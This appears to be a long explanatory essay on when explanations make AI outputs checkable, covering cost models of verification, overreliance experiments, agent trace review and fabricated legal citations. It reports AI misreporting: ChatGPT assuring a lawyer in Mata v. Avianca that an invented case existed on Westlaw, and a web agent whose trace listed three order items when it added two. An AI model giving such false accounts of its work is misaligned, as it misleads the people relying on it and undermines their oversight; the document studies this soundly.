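The model describes what a careful person should do. People may behave differently, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) found that they do respond to such costs and benefits. People may also misjudge *p*. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested the effect of a wrong belief on AI reviewers, which checked short briefs of nine financial figures drafted by another AI. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error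 as 10 hours. An error appeared in 30% of the briefs. When the reviewers knew this, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told them the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, so errors got through only because the reviewers checked less.

That experiment used a single model as the reviewer, so it isn't evidence about people. But it is a reason to be careful with claims of high accuracy. If a vendor's accuracy figure leads readers to underestimate *p*, they may skip the checking that the explanation was supposed to support.

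### Three regimes

The fuller of two explanations is worth having if it increases *k* + *c* by less than *p*(*L* − *R*) times the increase in the catch rate. For the citation, the worked trail raises the catch rate by 3 percentage points, which is worth $14.40, but costs $110 more. For the damages figure, the workbook raises the catch rate by 60 percentage points, which is worth $112,800, and costs $14,000 more.

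*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the same kind of rule for chains of AI systems that pass work to each other. It adds that checking the previous system's output doesn't catch errors made afterwards, so even a perfect check has limited value when most errors are made after it. Similarly, looking up a cited case shows the reader that it exists and what the court held, but not whether the argument built on it is sound.

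The comparison leads to three regimes:

1. A source pointer is enough. The pointer leads to something that settles the question, so the catch rate is already high and a fuller explanation can't add much. An output that is its own certificate, like a graph colouring, doesn't even need a pointer.
2. The output needs a worked trail. No place exists where the reader could look up the answer, but inputs and steps that the reader can test raise the catch rate enough to pay for the extra work.
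3. No explanation of the single output makes it checkable in time. Every available check costs more than accepting the output or redoing the task, or takes longer than the reader has.

Which regime an output falls into depends on the explanations available as well as on the task. The damages figure is in the second regime because the expert can supply a workbook. If the expert had used a chatbot and kept neither the prompt nor the calculation, only the narrative would be left, and the figure would be in the third regime.

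So the depth of explanation an output needs depends on how hard it is to check, and doesn't simply rise with the difficulty of the task. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was hard to find but needed no explanation to confirm. A spreadsheet that adds up a year of invoices is easy to produce but still needs a worked trail, because the reader can't check the total by itself. Wei's diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose, and no amount of explanation would let a reader confirm that it is healthy. As outputs get harder to check, the useful explanation first gets longer, and eventually has to be about something other than the output itself.

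### How much an explanation can save

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated how much review different AI outputs need in six kinds of financial document work, such as extracting the terms of a fund and reconciling accounts. The target was to leave errors in at most 1% of items. When the AI gave bare answers, a reviewer had to check all of them. When it also cited a passage for each answer and stated its confidence, the reviewer could check the least confident answers first and skip about half. That kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 setups. The reviewer saved work by knowing which answers to check, since the AI was no more accurate in this condition (94.8% of items were right, compared with 96.2% for bare answers).

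Ahuja credits the citations and the confidence ratings together, but the calculation uses only the ratings to decide what to skip. Citations would make each remaining check faster, but Ahuja didn't time any human reviewers to see by how much. The ratings were also unreliable when the models summarised real filings, where they were hardly better than chance at separating right claims from wrong ones. Making the AI check its own answers against the documents reduced the share to review from 49% to 44%. But it nearly doubled the running time and kept errors within the limit in one fewer setup, so the extra explanation was barely worth having there.

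Making outputs easier to check can also improve quality in a way that a better AI doesn't. In the model so far, every check takes a fixed time and catches a fixed share of errors. Lijo lets the checker decide how long to look. Suppose that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10 minutes, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. If an error remains, another minute of looking has a one-in-five chance of finding it, which would save 590 minutes. It is worth continuing until the chance that an error remains falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%.

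A careful checker stops at that point however good the AI is. If 10% of the AI's drafts contain an error, the checker spends about 12 minutes on each draft. If 1% do, the checker spends less than a minute. About 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in both cases, so the better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate. Once the AI's error rate is below 0.85%, the checker doesn't check at all, and further improvements to the AI do reduce errors. If an explanation halves the average time it takes to find an error, the share of drafts that go out with an error falls to about 0.42%. With the weaker AI, the checker also finishes sooner, after about 8 minutes.

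The exact result holds only if each minute of searching is as productive as the last and the checker knows the AI's error rate. In Lijo's simulations of other search patterns, the rate of errors that get past the checker drifts somewhat as the AI improves. The direction of the argument still supports the proposal. Someone who wants fewer errors to get through should look for ways to make checking easier and not rely only on a more accurate AI.

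### When explaining the output doesn't help

If no check is worth its cost, the reader has to accept the output or redo the task. Accepting is cheaper when *p* is below *R*/*L* (6% for the damages figure). The reader can learn whether *p* is that low from the system's record, but not from an explanation of the single output.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend such statistical evidence as an alternative to explanation. Their example is an automatic landing system that has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, which may justify using it even if nobody can explain a given landing. They note that statistical evidence works when people can define success precisely and are able to wait for some failures, but that it can't settle who was to blame for a particular decision. They also mention mathematical guarantees, like the proofs behind encryption, which need neither an explanation nor a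 record of past performance but are possible only for tightly specified problems.

A good record takes a lot of checking to build. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below some threshold *q*, a tester needs about 3/*q* correct outputs in a row, as Lijo notes. In the citation example, a reader should skip even the $10 lookup only if fewer than about 0.11% of citations are wrong. Showing this would take roughly 2,700 correct citations, or $27,000 of lookups, which a company that sells legal software could afford but a lawyer with one brief could not. For the damages figure, 49 correct analyses in a row would show that the error rate is below 6%. If each analysis can be confirmed only by redoing it, the record would cost about $2.9 million, and the error rate might still be different in a lawsuit over another kind of asset.

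A record also goes out of date. Deming's inspection rule assumed that the factory monitored its process continuously and kept out batches made while the process was out of control. A company that replaces the model behind its product, or starts using it for new questions, has changed the process. Deming hoped factories would improve enough to stop inspecting, but in several of the cases Papadakis studied, they still had to inspect every part.

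Where success is hard to define, nobody can build a track record. Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider explanation best suited to such problems, because it can expose a mistaken objective or a faulty input. That seems right as long as someone can judge the reasons. If nobody can, the only options left are to have a person do the work, at cost *R* in the model, or to redesign the task.

Redesigning the task can mean splitting it into parts that people can check separately. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested a version of this with AI agents that carried out 8 to 16 steps of online shopping, image editing or a cooking game. When users confirmed the work at chosen points along the way instead of only at the end, the whole task took 13.5% less time, and each confirmation was 38% faster because users had to consider only the latest steps. The time savings came mainly when the error was early.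 When it was late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Users could already check these tasks at the end, so the experiment shows that splitting a task makes checking faster but doesn't test whether it can make an uncheckable task checkable.

### When the checker doesn't bear the loss

In the model so far, the same person does the checking and suffers the loss. At work, an employee usually does the checking and the employer bears most of the loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) analyse this situation in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker decides whether to give a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. The employer sees only whether the task succeeded.

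If the AI is right with probability *a*, the worker alone is right with probability *h*, and the worker catches a share *d* of the AI's errors, a task given to the AI succeeds with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*dh*. This is the earlier formula for complementary performance, except that the worker no longer catches every error. More effort spent checking raises *d*, with diminishing returns. The worker weighs the benefit of success against the effort required, then does the whole task by hand, delegates it and checks the output, or delegates it without checking.

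Workers can switch abruptly between these. Every task the worker delegates has the same expected benefit or cost, so it is best to delegate all of them or none, and a tiny change in skill can tip the balance. (The switch becomes gradual if each additional delegated task costs the worker more than the last.)

Under the paper's default numbers, delegating without checking can benefit the worker but always leaves the employer worse off. Success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and each unit of effort the worker spends reduces the employer's payoff by 0.3 units. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker who delegates without checking therefore loses 1.4 units on average from the lower success rate, but is still better off if doing the task by hand would take more effort than that. The employer loses 2.6 units on average and gets back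 30% of the effort saved. Doing the task by hand takes at most 5 units of effort, so the employer gets back at most 1.5 units.

A better AI can increase the damage. If the AI's accuracy rises to 70%, a worker loses only 0.7 units by delegating without checking. Workers who can't check the output, and who need 1 unit of effort to do the task by hand, now delegate it instead, so their accuracy falls from 75% to 70%. This happens even though no one in the example is biased or overestimates the AI.

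Slightly better checking can also do harm. Take a worker for whom the task takes 1.25 units of effort and whose checking skill is just too low to make delegation worthwhile. With a little more skill, this worker starts to delegate and check, but catches only about 23% of the AI's errors, so the success rate drops from 75% to about 71%. In the model, an explanation that made errors slightly easier to find would have the same effect as a little more skill. A weak explanation, like the narrative in the damages example, could therefore be worse than none if it leads people to stop doing the work themselves. With much higher skill, the worker catches enough errors for the employer to benefit as well.

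Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI. The clinician got every finding right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 36.8%. Cases took 172.5 seconds alone and 116.8 seconds with the AI. Under the model, the clinician spent about 107 seconds per case on checking and caught 9% of the AI's errors, so working without the AI would have been better. The evidence is thin because the clinician using the AI got just one more case right than the AI alone, and the estimated catch rate depends on that case. The calculation also assumes that the clinician delegated the reading completely and then checked it, whereas many clinicians would look at the X-ray first.

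People who bear only part of the loss from an error are more likely to do a cheap check than an expensive one. In the citation example, a lawyer who would personally lose just $611 of the $10,000 would still look up the case. In the damages example, someone who had to pay for both the $15,000 check and any redo would study the workbook only if they stood to lose at least $143,000 of the $1,000,000. An organisation that demands a workbook may therefore get one that nobody opens, whereas even a reader with little at stake has reason to follow a pointer.

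Huang and colleagues consider several remedies. The employer can give the worker a larger share of the benefit from success, train the worker to check better, or, if it can observe the checking, pay for it directly. In the model, paying for checking makes more workers check what they delegate and reduces the number whose work gets worse, though the size of the effect depends on the worker's skill. In practice, checking is hard to observe because an employer can easily record that someone opened a workbook, but not how carefully they read it.

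## Do explanations help people only when they make checking easier?

An explanation can be worth the effort of reading it if it helps people catch more errors or makes each check easier. Fok and Weld argue that most of the explanations researchers have tested do neither. They theorize that an explanation lets a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. In support, they list 29 results from earlier experiments, mostly with AI models built for a single task, such as predicting income or reoffending.

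| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Did the person and the AI together beat both alone? | Results | Examples of explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 21 | Lists of the factors behind a prediction about a defendant, a loan or the price of an apartment |
| No | Unclear | 3 | Highlighted words in a review; written reasons for an answer to a logic question |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Highlighted paths through a maze; written evidence for a trivia answer |

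In the three unclear results, people also beat both when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. The table has no case where the team failed even though people could verify the answer.

Five "yes" labels assigned at random would match the five successes exactly about once in 119,000 tries. But Fok and Weld chose the labels themselves after the results had come out, and they don't describe a procedure, so the pattern is partly circular. For example, two of the experiments gave people an AI's arguments about questions on long documents. In the one that failed, which Fok and Weld label "no", people could only read the arguments. In the one that succeeded, which they label "yes", people could question the AI. Questioning an AI may well make its answers easier to verify, but someone who knew only how the experiments worked could reasonably have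 given both the same label.

Most of the "no" labels are more reliable. For example, a list of factors can't show whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome is in the future. The table is therefore decent evidence that explanations rarely help when they leave people unable to verify the answer, but much weaker evidence that they help when people can verify it.

### Highlighted text in two tasks

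Two explanations in the same format can differ in how much they help people verify an answer. Fok and Weld compare two AIs that explain their answers by highlighting text. One answers a question about where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence that gives his birthplace, which is enough to check the answer. The other labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. But the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader can't verify the label from the highlights alone.

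Someone who reads only the highlights will accept the wrong answer. To catch the error, they have to read the whole review, so checking the answer takes as much work as doing the task without the AI.

An explanation that lets people verify an answer may still save them too little work to matter. Before their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues began two studies in which an AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answer in the text. The highlighting was close to Fok and Weld's example of a verifiable explanation, but it did not seem to have a large effect on overreliance, and the researchers stopped the studies early without reporting figures. Many participants who got no highlights said they had skimmed or searched for the relevant words, which was easy even in a five-paragraph passage.

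### Avery and Blake

Fok and Weld give an example in which two people sort images with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Working alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Both can always tell when the AI is right. Over 1,000 images, each accepts the AI's 100 correct answers and sorts the other 900 alone, so Avery gets 820 right and Blake gets 550.

The example shows a problem with grading people's reliance on an AI by outcomes, which Fok and Weld call *outcome-graded reliance*. Avery and Blake both score almost perfectly, although Avery gets 180 images wrong and Blake gets 450. Grading by outcomes can also give the same behaviour opposite grades. Suppose an AI recommends approving two identical loan applications, and a bank officer follows the advice both times. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the officer is graded as relying on the AI appropriately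 in the first case and inappropriately in the second.

Fok and Weld instead grade reliance by whether the AI was expected to do better than the person, and call this *strategy-graded reliance*. This expectation can depend on the AI's answer. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, a person can accept its positive findings and check only the negative ones. Someone who considers only the AI's overall accuracy will either always defer to it or never do so, and therefore can't do better than the more accurate of the two would alone.

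Most experiments still count how often people accept wrong answers. But when a crowdworker earns a flat fee and the AI's suggestions are right 80% of the time, it may be sensible to accept a suggestion instead of spending minutes on a maze.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) set the difficulty of checking in their experiments, so they didn't have to label explanations after the fact. In five studies, 731 online workers had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. Some people also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The main measure in the first four studies was overreliance, defined as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

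| Study | Comparison | Change in overreliance (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Medium instead of easy maze, suggestion only | +3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| 1 | Highlighted path instead of suggestion only, easy maze | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) |
| 1 | The same, medium maze | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) |
| 1 | The same, hard maze | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) |
| 2 | Highlighted path instead of written directions, medium maze | −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) |
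| 2 | The same, hard maze | −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) |
| 3 | Path that stops at the wall instead of full highlighted path, hard maze | −1.48 (−3.60 to 0.49) |
| 4 | Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, hard maze | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) |
| 4 | Highlighted path instead of suggestion only, hard maze | −2.47 (−3.36 to −1.72) |

The paper doesn't state the scale of these estimates, but they look like log-odds. If so, −1.74 means the highlighted path cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by a factor of about 5.7.

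Study 1 (340 people) varied the size of the maze and whether people saw the path. Without the path, they accepted many more wrong suggestions on medium mazes (25 × 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 × 10). The path clearly reduced overreliance only on hard mazes (50 × 50). Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations don't reduce overreliance on easy mazes, since people can solve these without help. That is plausible, but the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on hard mazes.

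Study 2 compared the highlighted path with the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". It included 170 people from Study 1 and added 170 who got the written directions. Both explanations contain the same information, but the written directions take far more work to follow. People who got them accepted more wrong suggestions than people who got the highlighted path, and did no better than people who got no explanation. This is the best evidence in the series that the effort of checking matters, but the written-directions group joined later, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two explanations.

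In Study 3, the researchers tried to make the AI's errors obvious. For 16 new participants, the path stopped where it hit a wall, and for another 15, it turned blue there. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group made only about 45 decisions on wrong suggestions, too few to rule out an acceptance rate of several per cent. It is also unclear how a real system could offer such an explanation, because an AI that could mark where its path hit a wall could have avoided the mistake, unless a separate program did the marking.

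Study 4 (114 people) varied the pay for each correct answer on hard mazes. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents instead of 1 cent. The highlighted path had a larger effect than the higher pay.

Study 5 (76 people) measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation, not how often they accepted wrong suggestions. They chose repeatedly between doing a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The lower payment changed after each choice, to find the amount at which they would have no preference. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one (95% interval 5 to 29), and about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions (10 to 28).

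Together, the studies support a version of Fok and Weld's theory in which an explanation's value depends on how much work it saves. The results may not carry over well to other tasks, because every wrong answer in these mazes came with a visible flaw. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos acknowledged that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task itself, and said "maybe we need to build some."

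### Written reasoning from language models

The reasoning that language models write is often more like the written directions than the highlighted path. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) gave 559 people ten logic questions like those on the American law-school admission test. The AI got five of them right. People who saw only the AI's answers got 6.18 questions right on average, and people who also saw a summary of its reasoning got 6.11. The summary group trusted the AI more and took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the answer-only group.

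A third group read a different model's full reasoning, had to press a button to see its answer, and got only 5.46 questions right. Because of these differences, the lower score doesn't show that long explanations do harm. All three groups thought they had got about eight questions right.

An explanation can't help much on easy questions. In a study of *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that turns a model's reasoning into diagrams, people made 17 of 18 judgements correctly with the plain text, 16 with one kind of diagram and 17 with another.

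Reasoning can still affect how much people trust an answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, found no significant difference between showing a model's reasoning at once, after a delay or on request. The content of the reasoning mattered more to the 68 participants. Sun and colleagues report that correct reasoning raised trust, but so did expressions of certainty, which a model can produce just as easily when its answer is wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when the reasoning was flawed.

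*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which links to sources did better than explanations. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of right answers by less than explanations did, but they made people less likely to accept wrong ones. Fok and Weld's theory predicts this, since a source lets people look up the claim, while an explanation may only make it sound better.

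The layout of the reasoning also seems to affect how many errors people find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions by GPT-5 in six formats, with errors planted in some of the solutions. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of correct solutions. Although the most popular format was one that sets out a plan before carrying it out, people using it found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and wrongly flagged 19.2% of correct solutions.

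These figures are rough. In this part of the study, each person judged one problem in all six formats, so each format got at most 50 judgements, split between correct and faulty solutions. People could also have spotted an error by comparing two versions of the same problem. But if the result holds up, asking people which explanation they like is a poor way to find out which one helps them check a solution.

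### Reviewing an AI agent's work

Checking becomes harder when an AI agent takes dozens of steps on the web before it answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a system that browses the web for its user and keeps a trace of its actions, with summaries and screenshots.

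In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and reviewed its work. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. In another task, the agent added only two items to an online order, but the trace showed three, and the participant believed the trace.

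Participants complained that the traces were long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter designs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. The study used different tasks for each design, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

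For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace, and compared it with the ordinary trace. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary trace, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The standardised effect was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94. The paper's breakdown implies that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, and that the whole difference came from two correct answers they rejected when using the ordinary trace.

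The new interface seemed to save time. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, though the interval for this effect includes zero. It also made them more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The interface's green ticks may have contributed to this, because they appeared whenever the trace listed a requirement as met by the agent, even if the trace was wrong.

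This result doesn't fit neatly with the theory that easier checking leads to better decisions. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, and participants could use a web browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. The interface also made only some checks easier. A person could quickly confirm that a price on a screenshot matched the agent's answer, but still had to search the web to find out whether the agent had missed a better source. People often checked the arithmetic, for example, but missed an error elsewhere.

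### Help without an easier check

Fok and Weld's theory implies that an explanation shouldn't help people who can't check an answer at all. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to create this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers. The share of wrong answers that people accepted can be calculated from the paper's other figures.

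| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. These arguments were the only type of explanation that reduced acceptance of wrong answers by more than about one percentage point. However, people who read the full reasoning made just as many correct judgements, because they accepted more of the right answers. And with about 200 judgements per group, chance could easily produce a gain of 6.6 percentage points over showing the answer alone.

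Even if the gain is real, it may not be a counterexample to the theory, because the explanation may have made checking easier. People who read an argument against an answer know where to look for a flaw, and someone who can't solve a physics problem may still see that an objection is right.

Contradictions can also warn people about an error. Kim and colleagues found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or absent. An inconsistency gives the reader a reason to doubt the answer, even though it doesn't reveal the right one. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose a bad answer, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung. They expect such cases to be rare because wrong answers often come with believable reasons.

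Two experiments by de Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) are the clearest exception to the theory. People used AI suggestions to find the shortest path through a network in one experiment and to correct spelling and grammar in the other. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, apparently because they encouraged people to think critically. Performance varied with task difficulty and with how much people enjoyed effortful thinking. A partial explanation should be no easier to check than a complete one, so the benefit probably came from people doing more of the work themselves.

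Fok and Weld discuss other ways to make people think harder, such as having the AI present evidence for several options without recommending one. They warn that these methods take more time and effort and can make people too sceptical. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such methods, including a delay before the explanation appeared, led people to reject more of the AI's wrong answers but also more of its right ones. Those people did not do significantly better than people without an AI.

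Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only when they make checking easier is therefore probably too strong. An explanation can help people catch more errors by making a check easier, or by prompting them to make a check they would have skipped. Prompting an extra check takes more of the reader's time, so it suits a million-dollar damages figure better than a case citation that anyone can look up in minutes.

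## What must accompany AI work on court filings?

Court filings mix claims that anyone can check in seconds with claims that only a lawyer who knows the case can judge. Lawyers use AI to check filings against the court's rules on matters such as deadlines, length and signatures, and to supply or check legal citations.

Opponents do exploit breaches of the rules. In *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al*, a Delaware case, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick (2026) dealt with eight motions, including one to strike the other side's brief for exceeding the word count. An AI reporting a defect like that only needs to give the rule and the count. For a missing signature, it needs to give the rule and the page where the signature should be. For a late filing, it needs to give the rule, the date and the event that started the filing period. A clerk can confirm any of these in a minute or two without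 knowing how the AI found the defect.

A report of "no defects" is much harder to confirm, like the answer that a graph has no 3-colouring, because the clerk would have to go through all the rules again. A record of the AI's checks helps, such as a table with a row for each rule, showing what the rule requires, what the AI found and on which page. The clerk can then test any row as quickly as a reported defect. The table can't show that the list of rules is complete, and some judges add their own requirements. A court could fix that by publishing one list for everybody, which would work like the answer keys in Wei's essay.

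Nobody can list in advance everything that might be wrong with a citation. In *An v. Archblock* (2025), the Delaware Court of Chancery checked a sentence that a motion attributed to an earlier case, *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*. The sentence wasn't in *Deutsch*, which concerned a request for an arrest warrant. The judge then looked for another case containing it, but could only report being unable to find one "in Delaware or elsewhere". Proving that the quotation appears nowhere would have meant searching every opinion ever written.

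### What catches each kind of mistake

The Free Law Project, an American non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free database of court records, published a table of AI's legal mistakes in November 2026. The first two columns below follow Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The third adds what would make each check easier.

| Mistake | What catches it | What would make the check easier |
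| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake citation: the case doesn't exist | A free citation lookup | Nothing beyond the citation itself |
| Misstated case: the case is real but doesn't support the point | A careful read of the case | The page and passage that support the point |
| Bad law: a later court overturned the case or set it aside | A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a case | A link to the later decision or, if there is none, the name of the citator and the date of the search |
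| Weak argument: a concession or omission that hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | A list of the points conceded and the earlier arguments dropped |

Checking generally takes more effort further down the table. The exception is bad law, which a lawyer with a paid citator can spot in seconds, much faster than by reading the case. A person without a subscription may have no practical way to check for it. The Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it with more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

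CourtListener's web page looks up one citation at a time, but developers can check a whole brief at once against its more than 18 million citations. A match shows that the case exists, but a citation with no match may still be real and needs checking elsewhere, since no database is complete. Matches in an ordinary search also need a quick look, because judges now quote invented citations in opinions that criticise lawyers for using them. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis have started to label those opinions.

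When a citation can be looked up, more explanation from the AI adds nothing to the check. In the best-known case of this kind, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hackaday's *ChatGPT v the Legal System* (2023) reproduces an exchange in which one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* was a real case. ChatGPT answered that it was. Asked for its source, it replied that it had double-checked and that the case was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The lawyer could have searched either database in a minute, but he relied on ChatGPT's answer instead.

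A citation still needs the lookup even if the AI tool has a good record. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in AI tools built for legal research. Those tools have changed since, but in the worked citation example, skipping a $10 lookup made sense only if fewer than about 0.11% of citations were wrong.

Misstated cases are harder to catch because the citation leads to a real opinion. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a citation passes a citator search, and that a quick skim may confirm that the case is about a related area of law. If the case does support the point, the person citing it can show this quickly by giving the page and the passage. If it doesn't, the reader may have to read the whole opinion to be sure. So it makes sense to ask whoever cites the case for the passage.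 A passage can still mislead out of context, for instance if the judge was summarising an argument before rejecting it, but the reader at least knows where to start checking.

A lawyer can't look up whether an argument is weak. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. If the AI's draft came with a list of these concessions and dropped arguments, the client's lawyer could consider each one in a few minutes. The list would not include arguments that neither the AI nor the earlier filings raised. To find those, the lawyer has to think the case through, which is most of the work of writing the brief.

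### Linking a summary to the testimony

Like a citation, a summary of evidence can misstate its source, and it can also leave things out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for checking for both kinds of error. A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take from a witness before trial. The nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines, so checking a summary against one by hand is slow.

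The prototype first uses a language model to extract every self-contained fact from the transcript, with the page and line numbers of the supporting testimony. It then marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing. It also rates whether the summary's citations are accurate, cover the claim and are sufficient to support it. Clicking a citation in the list of facts opens the testimony at the cited lines.

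In one example, a summary gives the value of a "life insurance policy" as $10 million, but the cited testimony mentions the $10 million without mentioning life insurance. The prototype marks this citation as accurate and covered, but insufficient. A lawyer can see the problem in seconds by reading the cited lines, but might miss it by glancing only at the ratings, since two of the three are good.

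The list of missing facts addresses the harder problem, because it lets a lawyer check whether a summary left out anything important without reading the whole transcript. But a language model also wrote the list, and if both the list and the summary omit a fact, the lawyer can't tell from the screen that it is missing. Farzi and colleagues report neither an error rate for the list nor a trial with lawyers. They cite an earlier study in which highlighting the source text increased legal experts' trust in summaries and reduced their editing time. Neither result shows that the experts caught more errors, and the experiments with AI agents' traces suggest that a tidier interface can make people more confident in their mistakes.

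### Are fake citations becoming rarer?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material made up by AI. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 with more than five weeks left, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter.

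Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. He also told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered". That seems fair for the number of decisions, given how many filings courts receive, but that number can't include fake citations that nobody noticed.

Some of the decline is probably due to delays in collecting decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, leaving 944 cases from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. If the quarters go by the date of the decision, as the two totals suggest, Charlotin has since added more than 230 decisions from before 2026. Another 86 late additions would bring the third quarter of 2026 level with the first, and there has been even less time to collect decisions from the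 fourth.

Courts also take months to rule, so many decisions from late 2026 concern briefs written with older models. The decline may not be happening everywhere. A separate count of Canadian decisions in National Magazine's *The Missing Defendant in Canada's Fictitious Case Law Crisis* (2026) found 7 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in the first three and a half months of 2026.

Newer models also don't always invent fewer cases. For Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, researchers gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 made up 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant step backwards. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones, which take longer to check. The results don't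 cover models released in 2026, but they are relevant to court decisions issued that year because people without lawyers often use free chatbots.

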